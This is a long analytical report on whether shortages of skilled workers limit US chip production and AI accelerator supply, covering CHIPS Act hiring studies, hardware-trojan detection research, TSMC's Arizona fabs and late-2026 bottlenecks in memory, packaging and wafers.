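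Intel was also the biggest advertiser in Karsten and Koslosky's sample of job postings, which overlapped with the first of these cuts, so the company was advertising and eliminating jobs at around the same time. It may have needed different skills from those it was losing, or it may have advertised before its plans changed. Either way, its job advertisements are poor evidence of an overall lack of workers.

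Intel's job cuts may have helped the supply of AI chips by freeing experienced workers for TSMC, which was expanding in Arizona, where Intel also has fabs. In a news story republished by Fresh Start Women, a spokesman for the state's Commerce Authority said that officials were trying to match former Intel workers with TSMC and other growing companies. He couldn't say how many had moved. These workers already know how a fab runs, although they would have to learn TSMC's processes.

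The same cycle affected students of the ten-day Phoenix course, and many of the graduates surveyed were still looking for work. Karsten and Koslosky mention the slowdown in hiring and also that employers told people little about when they would need workers. In spring 2024, Fronteras Desk's *Phoenix's semiconductor hiring is slow despite federal investment* described students training for fabs that were still years from completion, while the industry predicted it would need up to 70,000 workers. By December 2025, chip jobs in Phoenix had become abundant, according to a New York Times article quoted in the forum post *Phoenix in need of Tech Workers for Semiconductor Fab Boom*.

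The early graduates had mostly trained too soon. Their trouble finding work counts against the claim that employers would take any willing worker, but a person with forty hours of instruction can't replace an experienced technician. Fabs could have been turning these graduates away while searching hard for people who had maintained lithography machines for ten years.

### Hiring around the CHIPS Act

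If suitable workers were as scarce as the industry claims, companies that wanted to expand quickly before the decline should have struggled to do so.

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, used quarterly employment records for American counties to study hiring around the time of the 2022 law. They estimated that the Act added 110 chip jobs per affected county when they compared counties that already had chip facilities with other counties that had high-tech industries. The estimate was 180 jobs when they compared counties with fabs to counties whose chip facilities were not fabs. Scaled up nationally, the results suggest about 15,000 to 16,000 additional jobs in chip production and closely related manufacturing, and perhaps another 15,000 to 30,000 in construction and supplying industries.

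The increase began in mid-2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, about a year before the Act became law. Erten and colleagues think executives expected subsidies and started hiring in advance. They also report higher wages in the affected counties. In *Comments and Discussion*, Pinelopi Goldberg considers the wage effects less reliable than the employment effects because the wage effects are not robust.

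Chodorow-Reich doubts that the comparisons reveal much about the Act. The method takes the change in chip employment in one group of counties and subtracts the change in the other:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \Delta_{\text{affected counties}} - \Delta_{\text{comparison counties}}$$

The second term is meant to capture what would have happened anyway, but the comparison counties never had more than 3,000 chip workers in total under either definition, so their employment could hardly change. The estimate is therefore roughly the average number of jobs that the affected counties gained for any reason. The county records also omit places where publishing a figure would expose an individual employer. In May 2021 those places had more than 46,000 chip workers, about a quarter of the total.

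Chodorow-Reich still thinks the growth was unusual, because chip employment grew faster than a weighted combination of other high-tech industries after May 2021. He is less sure that the CHIPS Act caused it. Most of the growth came before the signing, during a worldwide chip shortage, and employment then stayed flat for more than a year. Germany had no such law, but its chip employment followed nearly the same path once he removed jumps that occurred when statisticians reclassified factories. Neither he nor Erten and colleagues could establish whether removing those jumps was right. He also allows that both causes may have mattered, since the shortage may have created a need for more capacity and the promised subsidies may have brought it to the United States.

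The dispute over what caused the hiring matters less for whether workers were available. Chipmakers increased their workforce by more than 10% in about a year and a half, during the tightest American labour market in forty years, which is strong evidence against a fixed supply of chip workers. If global demand caused the hiring, the increase also supports the critics' view that employment in this industry rises and falls with orders. The evidence is weaker for engineers because the employment figures don't separate them from operators, so the companies could have grown by 10% and still been short of the workers who were hardest to find.

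### Scarcity within a larger surplus

The industry's best reply to the critics comes from AMTEC, which argues that chip workers belong to many small labour markets, divided by role, region and even the make of machine they know. A technician who has spent years on one company's lithography equipment can't readily replace someone who knows another's. AMTEC estimates that process engineers need 18 to 36 months of experience after they are hired, so raising starting salaries by 10% won't produce an experienced one in three months. AMTEC makes its money finding staff for employers, so it has an interest in making recruitment sound difficult, but long training times are well documented elsewhere.

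Long training times also change what the wage test can show. When a fab offers experienced engineers more money, most of those who accept will come from other fabs, so the total number of experienced engineers stays about the same until newcomers have been trained. A shortage could easily last two or three years even if every employer paid the market rate. It is unlikely to last twenty, because by then many people attracted by higher pay would have finished their training.

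The hiring cycle can create this sort of scarcity. Karsten and Koslosky describe companies that recruit heavily in good years and cut jobs in bad ones, which gives them a reputation for instability and drives people into other technology work. An engineer who leaves after a layoff may not be available when the next fab opens. Employers are then right that they can't fill the vacancies quickly, even though their own decisions produced them, as the critics say. Better pay and steadier employment would help over several years, but they wouldn't supply experienced engineers in time for a fab that opens next spring.

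Existing evidence counts more heavily against a general shortage than against a shortage of specialists. Much of what would settle the second question sits in companies' personnel records. The most useful data would follow particular occupations over time:

| Measure | If specialists are scarce | If poor pay and hiring cycles explain the vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of experienced process engineers | Rises faster than other engineers' pay | Keeps pace with other engineers' pay or falls behind |
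| Time to fill their jobs | Stays long even at the best-paying fabs | Falls soon after a fab improves its offer |
| Jobs found after a layoff | Other chip companies hire the specialists within weeks | Many remain unemployed or leave the industry |
| Reasons for resigning | Rivals offer much more money | Hours, promotion and insecurity matter most |

Researchers would need to separate process engineers from other engineers, and people with ten years' experience from new graduates. They would also need records from Taiwan and South Korea, because TSMC's fabs or SK hynix's memory plants there could be short of specialists while American engineers were looking for work.

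## The view that the people who check chips are the scarcest

Some people who work on chip security worry more about how few people check chips than about the total number of chip workers. At the National Academies workshop, Meredith Dyck of the NSA named talent development as the industry's top priority. In a session on building security into the supply chain, Brett Hamilton of the Applied Research Institute and Tim Booher of Boeing stressed the need for more hardware engineers.

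Besides verification engineers, assurance depends on three kinds of specialist. Hardware security specialists look for ways an attacker could misuse or alter a chip. Test and failure analysts examine finished chips electrically or by taking them apart. Government evaluators decide whether a chip is trustworthy enough for a weapon or a classified network.

The industry's projections don't count any of these groups separately. SIA's breakdown, which the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) repeats, divides the American workforce only into 206,000 people making chips, 100,000 designing them, 30,000 building chipmaking machinery and 9,000 developing design software. A shortage of 500 failure analysts would make up less than 1% of SIA's projected gap and wouldn't be visible in it. The evidence for this view is therefore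 mainly testimony from people who do this work, pay for it or sell it.

### Checks before manufacture

Chip designers buy many of their circuit blocks from other firms, and Hamilton called the growing use of these blocks a significant risk. A reviewer can simulate a block, compare its behaviour with its documentation and, if the supplier provides readable code, study how it works. This should find ordinary mistakes and clumsy backdoors. A hidden function that waits for a rare input is much harder to find by testing. Suppose it responds only to one particular 64-bit number, and a tester tries a billion different numbers every second for a year:

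$$\frac{10^9 \times 3.15 \times 10^7}{2^{64}} \approx 0.0017$$

The tester would cover about 0.2% of the possibilities. A specialist reading the code might notice the odd comparison in an afternoon, so skilled reviewers matter a great deal at this stage.

Blocks that handle encryption keys need another kind of test, because a circuit's power consumption can reveal the key it is using. At the workshop that Rekhi and colleagues recorded, Niels Samwel of the security company PQShield described tests that estimate how many measurements an attacker would need to recover a key. PQShield's strictest grade is for products that have to withstand attacks by expert laboratories, so a tester needs much the same skills as their staff to award it honestly.

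Verifying the whole design can miss flaws too. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which sells chip design software, expects verification tools to get better at reasoning about a circuit's physical form, but for now they work better on abstract descriptions. They also check only written requirements. If nobody has thought about whether one cloud customer's program could read another's data, there may be no test for it.

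Qualcomm's experience suggests that a shortage of rare talent is only part of the problem. Dan O'Loughlin, who described the company's work on vulnerabilities, said that their most common cause was a failure to follow its own processes, followed by gaps in tracing requirements back to the specification. Missing threat assessments were another important cause, and security specialists would help most with those. The two most common causes sound more like problems of discipline, which a company could reduce through better management as well as by hiring. Qualcomm has automated many of the checks so that its existing staff can cover more designs, and O'Loughlin said that the flaws it finds have become less severe over several generations of chips.

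Good designers aren't necessarily good at security either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on chip layouts for a 7 nm process. That is much closer to the processes used for current AI accelerators than those studied in most public research on trojans. Four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to make the layouts hard to tamper with, while three experts in hardware security and chip design tried to insert trojans. Even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the experts could exploit. The contest ended before manufacture, so it doesn't show whether inspecting the finished chips would have revealed the trojans.

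### Control of the manufacturing site

After sending the layout to a foundry, a designer has to trust the people who handle it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends first authenticating the design files, restricting access to them and logging every change. These procedural controls are cheap and should stop most outsiders who try to alter a file on its way to the foundry, but they offer less protection against an employee with legitimate access. The researchers point out that one such employee could swap parts of the circuit alone, and that normal production would then copy the change onto the chips.

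Catching that person takes someone who knows the process well enough to recognise an unusual change. Jeremy Muldavin, who spoke on behalf of a standards committee on the security of cyber-physical systems at the NIST workshop, described current practice as people watching people. He wanted to rely more on computer models fed with data from the factory's machines. He said GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, collects about 12 terabytes of this data a day, far more than any security team could read.

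The US Defense Department has gone further for its own custom chips. Its Trusted Foundry programme uses manufacturing sites that meet special security requirements, but the National Academies committee found that those sites are now far behind the leading edge. In about 2018, when technology companies were committing billions of dollars to AI infrastructure, the programme's most advanced process was 90 nm, so the department could not get a competitive AI chip from a closely controlled factory. Commercial accelerator designers have to rely on TSMC's controls and whatever checks they can make afterwards.

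### Comparing finished chips with their designs

The most direct way to check a foundry's work is to take a chip apart and compare it with the design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm.

Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured. The team couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This created a mismatch between chip and file, as altering the chip would have, and the other researchers had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

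Moos made ten changes per chip, all involving standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers assemble into digital logic. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip had a different working cell from the one in the file. The four chips contained 3,410,580 cells in total, so the 40 changes affected about one cell in 85,000.

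The researchers milled away the back of each chip, etched off the remaining silicon and took several thousand pictures of the cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together and lined them up with the design file. To find added cells, it looked for vias, the vertical connections between layers, where the file showed filler. Vias appear as bright dots, and filler shouldn't have any. To find replaced cells, it compared the picture of each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the file.

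The team found 37 of the 40 changes:

| Manufacturing process | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. That chip had the smallest features and the noisiest pictures, and a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Puschner was cautiously optimistic, and his colleague Steffen Becker suggested that a cleanroom and a microscope built for photographing chips would improve the results.

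Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 and concluded that better pictures would solve only part of the problem. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias. If two types of cell have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the pair scores 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means their patterns are identical.

Their method found every replaced cell in the original experiment, including the three the first team had missed. It cut false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. But on the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

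But the original changes were fairly easy to detect, because Moos had chosen them at random. When Dorschel and colleagues compared all the cell types of equal width, they found five pairs in the 28 nm library that did different jobs but had identical via patterns. Most were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one identical pair each, and the 65 nm library had none. An attacker who knew about these pairs could swap one cell for the other, and this kind of inspection would probably miss the swap.

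To show the possible harm, the researchers designed such a trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. In the 28 nm version, replacing two cells made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest level of access. They tested the design only in simulation and never manufactured it. The trojan would be exposed as soon as an ordinary program tried to do something reserved for the operating system. Hiding it better would require a trigger and more altered cells.

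The researchers defended against the attack by telling the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five pairs, which made the 28 nm design only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like anything in the approved design. Reviewers need two to four hours to check each library manually, and they don't have to repeat the work for every chip that uses it. A few specialists can therefore protect many designs, which makes their scarcity less worrying for this attack.

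The two studies apply only indirectly to AI accelerators, because neither examined anything finer than 28 nm, which is several generations older than Blackwell's process. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they base this on four libraries, only one of which showed a marked deterioration.

Size is a more obvious difficulty. The part of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined covered 0.962 square millimetres, so they needed about 37 hours of microscope time per square millimetre. Large accelerator dies are close to 800 square millimetres:

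$$800 \times 37.4 \approx 30{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

One microscope would take more than three years to inspect an accelerator, and longer if smaller features required sharper pictures. A specialised machine would be faster, and a laboratory could run several at once or examine only the most sensitive parts of the chip. Even so, hiring more analysts wouldn't speed up the inspection if the laboratory was waiting for its microscopes.

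Inspection also destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. This works well against a change to the design file or a mask, because every chip made from it carries the same change. It works badly if someone replaces individual chips later. If 1% of a large shipment is fake and a laboratory takes five chips apart, it will probably see nothing wrong:

$$0.99^5 \approx 95\%$$

Most organisations settle for quicker tests of whether a part works. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* attributes this to the demands of stronger methods, which require not only skilled analysts but also special facilities, expensive equipment and long hours.

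### Identity, integrity and location in the data centre

After installing a chip, a buyer can also check its firmware through remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the fingerprint with the key and sends the result to a server. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. At the NIST workshop, Matthew Areno of Intel described two related services, one that gives customers records of where components came from and one that checks the environment in which their software runs.

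Attestation can expose a counterfeit that lacks a valid key, or a genuine chip with altered firmware. It misses a trojan in the silicon if the chip still has its real key and runs approved firmware, and it fails if an attacker extracts the key and uses it in another device. Designing a good attestation system takes cryptographers, firmware engineers, and hardware security specialists who know how attackers get keys out of chips.

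Some American lawmakers want to use similar technology to find smuggled AI chips. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before companies could export them. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds limits how far away the chip can be:

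$$d \leq \frac{300 \times 10}{2} = 1{,}500 \text{ km}$$

Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server, or find another way to sign messages there with that key. The check is therefore only as reliable as the key's protection, and testing that protection requires the same people who test encryption blocks and take chips apart.

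How much extra work this creates depends on the design. A check that uses keys and firmware already present in an accelerator may need little more than new software and a careful review. A tamper-resistant chip that stops working when someone opens it would need new circuits or packaging. Verification engineers would have to check those circuits, and failure analysts would have to try to defeat them. A mistake could result in a faulty sensor, which might disable chips that nobody had tampered with. If the law required such features, the government would also need its own evaluators, or outside laboratories, to judge whether each company's version worked.

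### Who has the specialists

Large companies seem to have most of the expertise. Serge Leef of Microsoft, who closed the NIST workshop, divided the market for hardware security into four groups. Large organisations that badly need security have big teams of experts. Defence contractors have pockets of expertise, which they use to meet the terms of their contracts. Mid-sized chip and system companies understand the need for security but lack the expertise and don't see the economic value of changing. System integrators, which assemble products from other companies' parts, also lack the expertise. They are in a hurry and deal with security problems after the product is in use.

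Nvidia, Google and Amazon are presumably among the large organisations. If so, a shortage of security specialists threatens the design of the leading accelerators less than it threatens the smaller firms that supply design blocks and the companies that build servers around the chips. A start-up designing its first accelerator might be in the same position as Leef's mid-sized companies.

His description also raises the possibility that demand for specialists is lacking. A company that sees no value in hardware security won't advertise for a specialist, so there may be few vacancies even where chips badly need more checking. Training more specialists would then achieve little until somebody was willing to pay them. Leef compared selling security to selling vitamins, which is much harder than selling heart medicine. Muldavin likewise saw very little market preference for chips with good assurance.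 Shawn Fetterolf of Intel told the National Academies workshop that decisions about security ultimately come down to costs and benefits.

Accelerators may be an exception because cloud companies buy so many of them and care about security. Chris Irvine of Qualcomm said at the same workshop that demands from major customers such as cloud providers largely drove his company's security work. These customers can insist on more checking and pay for it, and their suppliers can then recruit specialists from companies that pay less. That would help accelerators but might leave fewer people to check other chips.

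Buyers also have little public information to judge how much checking is enough. Peter Mell of NIST found few published examples of hardware bugs, compared with thousands of software bugs each year. Some of the difference may be because chip companies keep their flaws private, so the low count doesn't show that they employ enough people to find them.

### Government evaluators and security clearances

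The Defense Department usually leaves the design of custom chips to contractors, but the National Academies committee thinks it needs modern design expertise of its own to work effectively with commercial companies. The committee suggests creating a centre for chip design and security that programme managers could consult, or placing the department's design teams inside companies that produce modern chips. It thinks the department would struggle to create competitive designs on the most advanced processes even with free use of a modern factory.

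AI makes this shortage more pressing. The department wants large numbers of the most advanced commercial chips, but the committee found that current policies prevent it from using most of them because foreign-owned companies make them abroad. The committee recommends reviewing the limits on commercial manufacturing and accepting more risk. If the department follows this advice, it will rely less on guarding particular factories and more on examining chips made elsewhere, so it will probably need more evaluators. Evaluators already face unpredictable work. Jeff Krieg of the NSA said that programmes often ask the agency to assess a wide variety of parts without advance notice.

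Clearance rules make evaluators harder to recruit. Those who work with classified information need a security clearance, which the US government normally grants only to citizens. But about 60% of engineering doctorates and half of engineering master's degrees at American universities go to students from abroad, according to SIA figures cited by the National Academies committee. About a quarter of foreign students who earn science and engineering doctorates leave the country, as do about 80% of those who earn master's degrees.

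If these rates hold for engineers, and the American graduates stay, then out of every 100 new doctoral engineers a commercial company can recruit from 85:

$$40 + 0.75 \times 60 = 85$$

An employer that needs citizens can recruit from about 40 people, less than half as many as an employer without that requirement. At master's level the difference is much smaller, 50 people rather than 60, because most foreign graduates leave. The citizenship requirement therefore matters most for jobs that require a doctorate, and it matters less over time as some foreign graduates become citizens.

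Training programmes can help citizens through the clearance process, but they don't remove the citizenship requirement. *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a study by students at the National Defense University's Eisenhower School, says that SCALE, a programme led by Purdue University that prepares students for defence work on microelectronics, includes preparation for a security clearance. The committee recommends granting permanent residence to people with advanced science and engineering degrees who work in the chip industry. This would help commercial employers immediately, but it would help government laboratories only years later, after those people had become citizens.

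These limits apply to a small part of the work on AI accelerators. An engineer who verifies a commercial GPU for Nvidia doesn't normally need a clearance, and Nvidia can employ engineers in other countries. Clearances restrict who can do the work when a government wants to evaluate the same GPU for classified use, or to examine it using knowledge of an adversary's methods that the government won't share with the manufacturer.

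## Whether a lack of workers delays AI chips

The industry's main warning is that fabs will open late for lack of workers. This is easier to check than most claims about the shortage because companies announce opening dates in advance. The usual example is TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC publicly blamed a lack of workers when it postponed production there.

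### The delay in Arizona

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, and construction began near Phoenix in April 2021. The builders finished the first fab's structure around the middle of 2022, a little late, and machines began to arrive that December. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) reports that equipping a fab normally takes about a year. But in July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that production would slip to 2025. He said too few workers had the specialised skills to install equipment in a fab.

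TSMC was missing a small group of workers. About 12,000 people were already working on the site each day, and TSMC arranged to send about 500 more from Taiwan, according to *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023). The team from Taiwan knew how to install the machines, get them running together, and build a fab's mechanical and electrical systems. Local workers were unfamiliar with what TSMC required.

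TSMC was also in dispute with construction unions. Its founder, Morris Chang, described President Biden's pledge to build the fabs with union labour as "painful". A spokesperson promised that the Taiwanese specialists would stay for a limited time and wouldn't affect the people already on site. The two sides reached an agreement in late 2023, according to *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024).

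The fab began making trial wafers in April 2024. That October, Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said in a webinar that the fab's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. TSMC says high-volume production started in late 2024.

How late the fab was depends on its original target date. Shilov gives early 2024, which makes the delay somewhat less than a year. Gordon gives late 2024, which would mean that the fab opened roughly on time and most of the delay Liu announced never happened. The installation work does seem to have overrun, since the first trial wafers came 16 months after the first machines. The common claim that the shortage of installers delayed TSMC by about a year is best read as an upper estimate.

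Liu was short of people to install machines, and most of that work ends when production begins, so the case doesn't show that American staff couldn't run the fab. The yield figure suggests they could, but it is limited evidence. It reached the press through someone who attended the webinar, it describes early production, and TSMC had already worked out the 4 nm process in Taiwan. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the yields more modestly, as comparable to Taiwan's.

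The workers who achieved those yields also had a lot of help. TSMC sent American engineers to Taiwan for up to 18 months of training, and Yu found in November 2026 that TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix were still bringing hundreds of experienced staff from Taiwan and South Korea to help run new American plants. Americans and Taiwanese working together can evidently run an advanced fab well, but it is unknown how well the Americans would do alone.

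The delay probably reduced the world's supply of AI accelerators only slightly, even if it lasted a full year. Shilov put the fab's planned output at 20,000 wafers a month, about a fifth of what one of TSMC's largest Taiwanese sites makes. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck when the fab opened. Most extra processor wafers would therefore have had to wait to be packaged. TSMC didn't start making Blackwell wafers in Arizona until October 2025. Much of the fab's output goes into phones and watches, and Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026.

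### Other explanations for the delay

TSMC had reasons to blame the workforce. In July 2023 it was still negotiating with the US government over subsidies, and public difficulties in Arizona may have helped its case. Gordon reported that TSMC hoped for about $15 billion in support and disliked some of the conditions, including profit-sharing. It eventually won $6.6 billion in grants. NIST lists $65 million of that, about 1%, for the workforce.

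TSMC also had less reason to hurry to open the fab, because it expected its 2023 sales to fall by 10%. But it sent hundreds of technicians across the Pacific, which it probably would not have done if it wanted the delay.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the delay. TSMC had doubled its planned Arizona investment to $40 billion only seven months before it announced the delay, so it must have thought the costs bearable. Cost is still a good reason to build in Taiwan instead, since TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call.

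Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has blamed overregulation and local inspectors for slowing TSMC's American expansion, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Building permits can't explain the 2023 delay, because the building had been standing for a year. Inspectors might have slowed the work of connecting machines to gas and power, but Liu didn't mention them.

Poor management is the hardest cause to separate from a lack of workers. Hawkins reports that workers at the site struggled with safety and management problems. If local crews didn't know TSMC's requirements, the company may have taught them too little during the year and a half before the machines arrived. There would still have been a shortage of workers in July 2023, but better planning could have prevented much of it.

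The second fab's schedule suggests that customer demand affects opening dates at least as much as the supply of labour. TSMC first aimed to open the fab in 2026, then in 2027 or 2028, and had settled on 2028 by the time of the federal award. In January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, 2026). By October the target was the third quarter of 2027. TSMC would have had trouble committing to these earlier dates if it could not find installers.

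By December 2026, TSMC's plants in Arizona had reached very different stages, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the October earnings call and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*:

| Plant | What it makes or will make | State in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm wafers | Running | Since late 2024 |
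| Second fab | 3 nm wafers | Building finished in 2025; machines going in | Target: third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm wafers | Under construction; first machines due September 2027 | Target: end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm wafers | Site preparation under way by July | – |
| Fifth fab | Not specified | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | Packaged chips | Early construction | No date announced |

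### Fabs without customers

Intel's fab in Ohio is much further behind schedule than any fab in Arizona. Intel first planned to start production there in 2025, but in early 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. According to Hawkins, by October 2024 financial pressure had led Intel to delay projects around the world and consider selling assets. In July 2025 Intel said it would slow construction in Ohio further to keep its spending in line with demand.

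Intel was also laying off thousands of chip workers at the time, so a shortage of them is very unlikely to be why it postponed the fab by five years. The layoffs don't rule out a shortage of electricians in Ohio, which could have added some delay, but such a shortage usually adds only months. Intel's finances and customer demand better explain the rest of the delay.

Samsung's fab in Texas is a more mixed case, because a lack of workers may be a problem now but did not cause the earlier delay. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung was delaying the fab's completion because it lacked customers. Later that month Elon Musk announced that the fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip, which gave Samsung a reason to hurry. The Samsung executive Jon Taylor has since said that he worries a lot about finding technical staff. He may well be right, because a company has little need to staff a fab until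 it has something to make there.

### What limits output in late 2026

Newer American fabs have contributed little to the supply of accelerators so far. To find out whether a shortage of workers limits that supply now, one has to look at the inputs that the leading chip designers are competing for.

Almost everyone in the industry reports a shortage of something, but several inputs can be scarce without all of them holding back production. Suppose suppliers can provide enough memory for 100 accelerators, enough packaging for 104 and enough processor wafers for 106:

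$$\text{output} = \min(100, 104, 106) = 100 \text{ accelerators}$$

Only memory limits output until it reaches 104 accelerators, when packaging becomes the limit. A chip designer that wants 150 will still complain about all three suppliers, with good reason, because none of them can supply enough for 150.

**Memory** is the strongest candidate for the binding constraint on AI chip supply in late 2026. IDC, a market research firm, estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). That estimate covers all kinds of memory, so it doesn't directly measure the shortage of HBM. IDC also says that prices for DRAM, the type of memory chip in HBM stacks, have risen two- to threefold, which suggests that buyers can't do without it.

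Nvidia has also asked TSMC to consider making advanced memory, according to a report by The Information that Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI*, and TSMC has begun to draw up plans. These plans won't increase current output, but the request suggests that Nvidia's existing memory suppliers can't meet its needs, since a company doesn't usually ask its foundry to enter a new business if they can.

The memory shortage seems unlikely to ease soon. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doesn't expect SK hynix's new plants to ease it until late 2027 at the earliest (*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*), and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, thinks 2027 could be worse than 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). In the meantime, memory companies can switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. They already favour HBM, which is partly why phones and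 PCs are getting more expensive. Because half of memory capacity still goes to uses other than AI, accelerator makers have some room to grow by taking supply from other buyers.

**Packaging** capacity was still tight in mid-2026, even though TSMC had expanded it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported that Nvidia and other designers faced shortages because TSMC lacked both packaging and leading-edge wafer capacity, and that some of the work was going to other assembly companies. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, reported that by October AMD and Nvidia had each invested in expanding the supply of packaging, testing and substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit. More packaging would have helped in the summer if the designers had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM)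 to go with it, but it is unclear whether they did because their HBM stocks are private.

**Leading-edge wafers** have become scarcer since 2025, when AI companies could still get more by outbidding phone makers. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target. In April 2026 it made an exception and announced more 3 nm capacity, TrendForce (2026) reported. In July its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between demand and leading-edge capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026).

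Wei was speaking to investors, who like to hear that demand is strong, but TSMC's revenue figures support him. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, server processors and networking chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for smartphones. AI companies have already taken much of the capacity they could take from phone makers. Even if memory became plentiful now, a shortage of wafers or packaging would probably keep output from rising much.

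The supply of **machines** limits how fast companies can add capacity, but has less effect on fabs that are already equipped. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in October that equipment supply was tight, although the company had planned ahead with its suppliers. Wu (2026) reports in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that equipment is now the bottleneck for substrate makers too.

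The complaints of late 2026 are about chipmaking equipment in general, so they don't show that lithography machines are the scarcest kind. People often suspect that they are, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced ones. TSMC isn't waiting for ASML's newest type, High-NA EUV, which it doesn't plan to adopt until 2030, but it still needs the older types for every new fab.

**Power** works differently, because a shortage of it would reduce accelerator production only if cloud companies cut their orders. Accelerators count as output even if nobody can plug them in. In June, Wei listed power among the bottlenecks in the AI supply chain (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). By October he was more relaxed. TSMC had sent teams to check on American data centres and their power supply, and he said the cloud companies were well prepared. Because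 accelerators are sold out, more electricity would let companies run more of them but wouldn't increase production.

Workers don't appear in these accounts. Wei's list in June was power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. An analyst on the October call asked about power, funding, HBM, substrates, packaging and lasers. SEMI is the association that warns most loudly about the workforce, but the abstract for a SEMI talk by the memory analyst Mike Howard attributes slow growth in memory supply to limited capital, long waits for machines, the conversion of production lines and the time needed to build fabs.

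In October 2026, Wei and Huang described the fastest expansion in TSMC's history, and their prepared remarks mentioned tight equipment supply but no shortage of staff. Such an omission is usually weak evidence, since investors can count machines more easily than good process engineers. It means more coming from TSMC, which was willing to blame a lack of workers in 2023.

### Whether labour lies behind the other limits

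The industry can reasonably reply that memory plants and packaging lines need workers too, and that the companies that make chipmaking machines need engineers to build and install them. A shortage of machines might therefore be a shortage of the people who make them. TSMC alone plans 13 more fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. In Arizona it employs 3,500 people, and the finished site is supposed to provide more than 10,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

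Whether a few more workers would have led to more accelerators depends on the year. This question is more useful than whether a shortage can be traced back to labour, because people make everything, so any shortage could be traced back that way.

In 2026, skilled engineers could raise output mainly by improving yield. HBM is a good example, because a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. Suppose that a memory company bonds 12 layers and each bond succeeds 99% of the time. If its engineers raise that to 99.5%, the share of good stacks goes from

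$$0.99^{12} \approx 88.6\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.995^{12} \approx 94.2\%$$

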